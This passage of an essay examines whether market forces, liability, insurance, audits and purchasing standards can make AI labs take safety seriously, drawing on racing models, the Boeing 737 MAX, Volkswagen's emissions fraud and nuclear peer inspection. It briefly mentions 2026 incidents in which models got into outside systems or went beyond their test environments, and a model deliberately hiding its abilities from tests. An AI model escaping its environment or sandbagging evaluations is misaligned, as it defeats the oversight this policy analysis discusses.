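The two products are likely to have some of the same faults, because AI companies use similar methods. With a moderate correlation of 0.5 between their risks, there is a 33% chance that both are safe. The result then depends on how much of the market the first company keeps:

| Market share kept by the first company | Value of launching first | What the companies do |
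|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1.3 billion | Both launch without testing |
| 70% | $0.65 billion | Each launches early only if it expects the other to |
| 60% | $0.33 billion | Both test first |

In the middle case, a company that launches alongside its rival has only half the market, so its expected loss is $0.5 billion instead of $1 billion. That makes an early launch worthwhile if the rival also launches early, but not if the rival waits. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Both companies would be better off if they both tested, so a believable assurance from each that it will test could be enough to stop the race.

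A reputational penalty can also stop the race in this model. If lost trust raised the cost of an unsafe product from $10 billion to $13 billion, both companies would test before launching, even if the first to launch kept 90% of the market. But the penalty has to grow with the advantage of being first. High switching costs increase that advantage and weaken the penalty, because they make customers less likely to leave the first company, even after a failure.

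Competition can make companies more cautious. If testing is unreliable and the two products have similar faults, each company may prefer to let its rival launch first and learn from what happens. At very high levels of risk, neither launches early. If an unsafe product costs its maker as much as a safe one earns in a period, this happens once the chance of danger reaches 73%. The threshold would be higher if the company paid for less of the harm.

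Choi and colleagues call some of this waiting "insufficient entry" because the companies could earn more by launching sooner, but it may still be good for the public. In the model, the best outcome is for both companies to wait if a catastrophe would do enough harm to outsiders and later benefits and harms count about as much as earlier ones.

### Boeing and the airlines' only alternative

A company has little to fear from competitors that can't serve its unhappy customers. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down in response to a faulty sensor. Authorities around the world grounded the model, and the United States did not let it fly passengers again until late 2020.

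| Year | Boeing deliveries | Airbus deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 |
| 2023 | 528 | 735 |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 |

Boeing's deliveries fell by more than half in 2019, but mostly because it couldn't deliver the grounded MAX. In June 2019, with the MAX still grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them. Airlines canceled more than 600 MAX orders in 2020, when the pandemic had also left them with far more planes than they needed.

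Airbus, the only other large maker of such planes, already had a waiting list of several years. An airline that left Boeing would have had to join that list and probably retrain its pilots and mechanics. If every airline had abandoned the MAX, many would have had no new planes.

In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight. The US aviation regulator stopped Boeing from increasing production, and a strike later that year reduced deliveries further. Boeing delivered 600 planes in 2025 and won more net orders than Airbus. The earlier crashes still cost it more than $20 billion, so it had financial reasons to avoid another. But regulators imposed much of that cost by grounding the plane, and customers who distrusted Boeing could impose much less.

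AI customers can choose from more than two suppliers, and many can switch faster than an airline can. But a large customer can leave only if another lab has enough computing power to serve it. If a scandal had hit Anthropic's main rival in the summer of 2026, Anthropic could have taken only some of the rival's business because it was short of capacity.

### Volkswagen's fraud and other German carmakers

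When buyers blame a whole industry, part of the reputational penalty falls on companies that did nothing wrong. In September 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to reduce their pollution during official tests but not on the road. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the scandal reduced US sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart by about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion.

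The researchers built a model of how Americans choose cars to separate several effects. Other German brands gained sales from buyers who left Volkswagen, while some buyers turned away from diesel cars. The largest effect was a loss of trust in German carmakers, which outweighed the customers the other German brands gained from Volkswagen. A simpler comparison with other manufacturers gave consistent results, and internet searches and social media posts also suggested that people thought less of German cars.

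The $5.2 billion is lost revenue, so the other carmakers lost much less in profit, but Volkswagen did not have to compensate them. The trust that companies in an industry share is called their collective reputation, and each company has too little reason to protect it. Suppose the loss of trust after a failure costs an industry $10 billion, and the company responsible bears $3 billion. It will ignore the other $7 billion when it decides how careful to be.

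Shared blame also gives customers less reason to leave. If a scandal convinces them that all AI models are equally unsafe, they see no reason to switch developers, and the careless developer keeps their business.

### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

Companies that know they will share the blame can try to make each other more careful. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but other nuclear operators realized that one more accident at any plant could end their business too. By December they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose history Joseph Rees tells in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO inspects the plants of all US operators.

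INPO sends teams of its own staff and experts from other operators to each plant about every two years. The teams spend days watching people work, then grade the plant. INPO does not publish the grades, but the industry's chief executives learn each company's results at a private meeting. Plants with poor grades also pay more for insurance.

The executives therefore had a reputation to protect among their peers. Most of their customers could not have switched suppliers, because utilities at the time had regional monopolies. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, cites INPO as evidence that an industry can develop a safety culture before regulators require one.

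INPO's power had limits. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, its private criticism became much more effective once the government had closed the plant. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years without getting enough improvement. In March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives left.

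Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators earned more when their reactors kept running.

### Whether AI labs would do the same

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield examined when AI companies would cooperate on safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) summarizes the five conditions that help:

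- Companies trust each other to be careful too.
- They all gain from safe development.
- A careful company loses little if another one cheats.
- The cheater gains little.
- A failure hurts the whole industry.

Nuclear operators met most of these conditions. They didn't compete for each other's customers, so a utility couldn't take another's market by cutting corners. AI labs do compete, and one that launches first can take a rival's market. Labs can also gain from a competitor's scandal, as Anthropic did when users were angry with OpenAI over its Pentagon deal. They therefore have less reason to prevent each other's ordinary failures than nuclear operators had.

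A catastrophe would be different, because governments might restrict every lab. Even the smaller failures of 2026 had some shared political consequences. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models had got into outside systems or gone beyond their test environments. On September 29, all three signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord's four layers of protection are internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

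The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings could grow into something like INPO, but the accord leaves each company to arrange its own audits, sets no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the accord only "a start".

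Labs have some means of inspecting each other. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. Inspecting a rival's internal systems would be much more sensitive, because an inspector might see research worth billions of dollars. A separate organization with its own staff could reduce that problem, as METR already does to some extent. Competition law might also allow labs to share safety tests more readily than to agree on slower releases.

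The most important thing missing is an authority that can act when a lab ignores its peers. Without one, an AI version of INPO could still spread good methods and embarrass careless executives, but it would have the least influence over a lab that thought it was about to win the race.

### Damage larger than the company

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why the threat of paying for harm works poorly on someone who can't afford to pay. A company is judgment-proof if the harm it causes exceeds its assets, because a court can't collect more than the company has. The company will therefore treat any harm greater than its assets as if it cost only what those assets are worth.

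Suppose a company worth $800 billion risks doing $5 trillion of damage. Its owners would normally lose no more than the company's value, or 16% of the damage, because limited liability protects the rest of their wealth. If the yearly chance of disaster is 1% and a safety measure would halve it, the measure prevents an average of $25 billion of damage a year but saves the owners only $4 billion. They would therefore reject it at a cost of $10 billion a year, even though the benefit to society is well above that.

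Some AI labs are now worth more than the company in this example. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September 2026, and Anthropic briefly passed $2 trillion when its shares began trading.

| Value of the company | Largest share of a $5 trillion loss it can bear | Most it would pay each year to halve a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.1% | $25 million |
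| $800 billion | 16% | $4 billion |
| $1.4 trillion | 28% | $7 billion |
| $2 trillion | 40% | $10 billion |

These figures are the most that owners can lose. Victims could collect less, because a lab's market value depends mainly on profits it has not yet earned, and much of that value would vanish after a disaster instead of going to them.

Lost trust also adds nothing to the deterrent once damages are large enough to bankrupt the company, because a bankrupt company has no profits left to lose when customers leave.

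The problem has already arisen in nuclear power. The Japanese utility TEPCO was worth about ¥3.4 trillion just before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011. Japan's government has since estimated the cost of compensation, cleanup and dismantling the reactors at more than ¥20 trillion. Japanese law set no limit on TEPCO's liability, but the company couldn't pay, and the government had to rescue it.

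Shavell also shows that a company's spending on care depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, whereas under negligence it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks reasonable. In the $800 billion example, taking reasonable care under a negligence rule would remove the 1% chance of losing the company to a lawsuit, so the owners would spend up to $8 billion on care instead of $4 billion. This works only if courts can tell what reasonable care is, which is difficult when engineers disagree about how to make a model safe.

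### Harm that ends repeat dealings

Reputation deters a company because people will decide later whether to deal with it again. If the harm kills those people or permanently destroys the economy they trade in, they can't punish the company by refusing. The model by Choi and colleagues excludes this case because it assumes that a company can stop the damage by taking an unsafe product off the market.

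An AI catastrophe could cost the public far more than it costs the developer's owners. The economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. That implies a willingness to pay $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death, or about $34 trillion for the whole US population. For the owners of a $2 trillion company, a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $20 billion, about 1,700 times less.

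The owners and managers would also die in such a catastrophe, so they have a strong personal reason to avoid it. But each of them weighs their own life and perhaps the lives of people they love, not those of 340 million others. Someone who expects a rival to take the same risk may also think they would be little safer if they stopped.

### Making developers liable

Liability can make a company pay for harm to people who have no business to withdraw from it. Choi and colleagues calculate how much a single company without competitors should pay if courts want its decisions to match society's interests:

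liability = total harm ÷ (1 + consumers' benefit per dollar of profit)

The right liability is smaller than the harm because the company captures only part of its product's benefits. If consumers gain $3 for each dollar of profit, a company that causes $5 trillion of harm should pay $1.25 trillion, which is still more than the company's $800 billion value. When several companies compete, the right liability aligns their joint interests with society's, but each may still want to launch first.

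*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes collecting some of the damages before a disaster. If a model causes modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. If a failure did $10 million of damage but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion, the added damages could be around $1 billion, which a large lab can pay.

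*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a related reason for hope. In its model, too, companies can race toward AGI while expecting to lose money. But the paper concludes that well-designed liability can discourage an unsafe launch even if the worst outcome is extinction, because smaller disasters and extinction would come from the same failure to control the AI. So a company that can't tell which it risks would have to guard against both.

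Both proposals work best if dangerous models usually cause smaller accidents first, or if the same precautions prevent small and large disasters. But better testing for false answers might do nothing about a model that deliberately hides its abilities. Courts would also have trouble estimating a one-in-a-thousand chance of something that has never happened.

US law on who pays for AI harm was still unsettled in early December 2026. No federal statute covered it comprehensively, so victims mostly relied on state negligence and product-liability law. Two Senate bills from 2025, neither of which had become law, took opposite approaches. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers who publish enough information about their models from some lawsuits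 over professionals' use of AI.

States could go further, but the federal government may challenge their laws. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, the Justice Department created a task force in January 2026 whose only job is to contest state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The threat of a challenge could discourage a state from passing a strict liability law, even one that might survive in court.

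Courts have begun to address whether AI companies are liable for harm their products cause. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the suicide of a 14-year-old user to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will rule in the case on whether a chatbot is a product.

### Making developers insure

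A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. In the $800 billion example, the owners' expected loss is $8 billion a year, but an insurer would have to charge at least $50 billion a year to cover all $5 trillion of damage. Most of that premium would protect other people. If the law required full insurance, and the insurer lowered the premium by $25 billion when the company halved its risk, the owners' incentive to be careful would reflect the full damage.

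Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, note that higher premiums have led owners of commercial property in high-risk areas to replace roofs and make other improvements. They also argue that insurance against cyberattacks encourages better security. But insurers know much less about how a new AI model might fail than they do about roofs, and they have no long record of past AI disasters to learn from. One fault in a widely used model could also lead to claims from thousands of customers at once.

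Nobody could sell a $5 trillion policy today, because the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, have well under $1 trillion in combined capital. Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These could bring in more capital, but the entire market for them is tiny compared with $5 trillion.

The US liability scheme for nuclear power could be adapted for AI developers. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each site must have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators therefore have a financial reason to care about each other's safety, which also makes mutual inspection more attractive. However, the Act normally limits their liability to that total,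 which is only 0.3% of $5 trillion.

Smaller compulsory policies could still be worthwhile. An insurer with $50 billion at stake would want to inspect a lab and could raise the lab's premium long before an accident. Any safety improvements the lab made in response might also reduce the risk of a much larger disaster. But if insurers judged the risk badly, or charged every lab the same premium, the policies would compensate victims without making labs more careful.

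### Audits that buyers can trust

Insurers, courts and customers need to know how careful a developer is. The White House accord calls for independent auditors, but a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can favor one that finds little. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note this conflict of interest in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* and mention proposed conditions for independent evaluation, including rules on access, payment that depends on the result, and when evaluators should withdraw.

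Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked a sample of the results. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

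A similar system for AI would take the choice of auditor away from labs. Auditing a model would still be harder than measuring smoke, because a model can pass every test and still behave badly in a situation nobody tried. In Gujarat, a regulator could also punish the polluters that auditors identified, but the AI accord provides no equivalent.

Public scores can mislead buyers even if the evaluator is honest. In a simulation by Dave and colleagues, keeping a test's questions secret narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. The simulation can't show what real companies would do, but it gives reason to doubt that a hospital and a bank could both learn everything they need to know from one safety score.

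### Purchasing standards

A large buyer can demand evidence that small customers cannot. If a government bought only from labs that had passed an independent audit, a careless lab would lose sales without anyone having to prove it had caused harm. Arbel recommends giving safe developers priority in government purchasing and suggests a tax credit of, say, 10% for customers who use certified AI. The credit would also give foreign developers that want American customers a reason to get certified.

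Arbel compares two carmakers to argue that safety can sell. In 1956, Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 but gained no advantage over its competitors. Three years later, Volvo introduced the three-point belt, let other manufacturers use the design, and built a very successful brand around safety. The comparison is encouraging, but a seat belt protects the buyer. Buyers have much less reason to pay extra for an AI model that is less likely to help a criminal hurt someone else, so a tax credit would have to provide more of the incentive.

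How labs make money could matter too. CNAS (2026), a national-security think tank, points out that customers may demand more safety and security under some business models than under others. A lab that sells to hospitals will probably face harder questions about safety than one that sells advertising.

Purchasing standards also depend on information that other buyers can see. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting the most capable models before release. Participation was voluntary, and only selected companies would know the details, so a lab's customers could not use the framework as a standard. A powerful buyer can also punish a lab for being cautious, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

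### How much markets can do

The case for relying on markets begins with customers' own fears. Tomei and colleagues argue that uncertainty about AI's risks is a major reason why large companies hesitate to use it, so developers can earn money by reducing that uncertainty. They describe how a cautious investor or customer might value a project:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − dislike of risk × variability of the return

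Suppose one AI system would earn a hospital $100 million on average with a standard deviation of $80 million, and a safer one would earn $90 million with a standard deviation of $20 million. If the hospital accounts for risk by subtracting half the standard deviation from the average, the first is worth $60 million to it and the second $80 million. It would choose the safer system without a regulator requiring it. Audits, insurance and published information help because they let the hospital see the difference between the systems.

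Markets may also adapt faster than laws. An insurer can change its conditions when a new kind of attack appears, while a legislature may take years to respond. A multinational customer can apply the same standard in countries with very different rules. As Arbel argues, positive incentives are easier to pass than restrictions when politicians want to win a race with China.

But the hospital counts only its own returns. A risk to people in another country affects its choice only if it expects to pay for the harm or cares about those people. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out such harms unless somebody adds them, and that market forces alone may not protect society. They also note that excitement about AI can make investors underestimate risk, which weakens the mechanism when labs are raising the most money.

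Rivalry limits what better information can do. In the Toulouse model, both companies may know that their products are probably unsafe and still launch them. Choi and colleagues conclude that direct regulation may be necessary because governments have few ways to reduce the advantage of being first. They also suggest supporting models that anyone can download and run, which would make customers less dependent on the leader. Gan finds that labs would slow down if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, because none could then get ahead. Gan acknowledges that this would also give the findings to foreign rivals.

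Most of the market tools depend on law when the harm falls on outsiders. An insurer has no reason to charge for damage that no court would make its customer pay for, and a lab that expects a bad audit can refuse one. Compulsory insurance and audits would remove those choices while leaving insurers and auditors to work out which precautions are worth the money.
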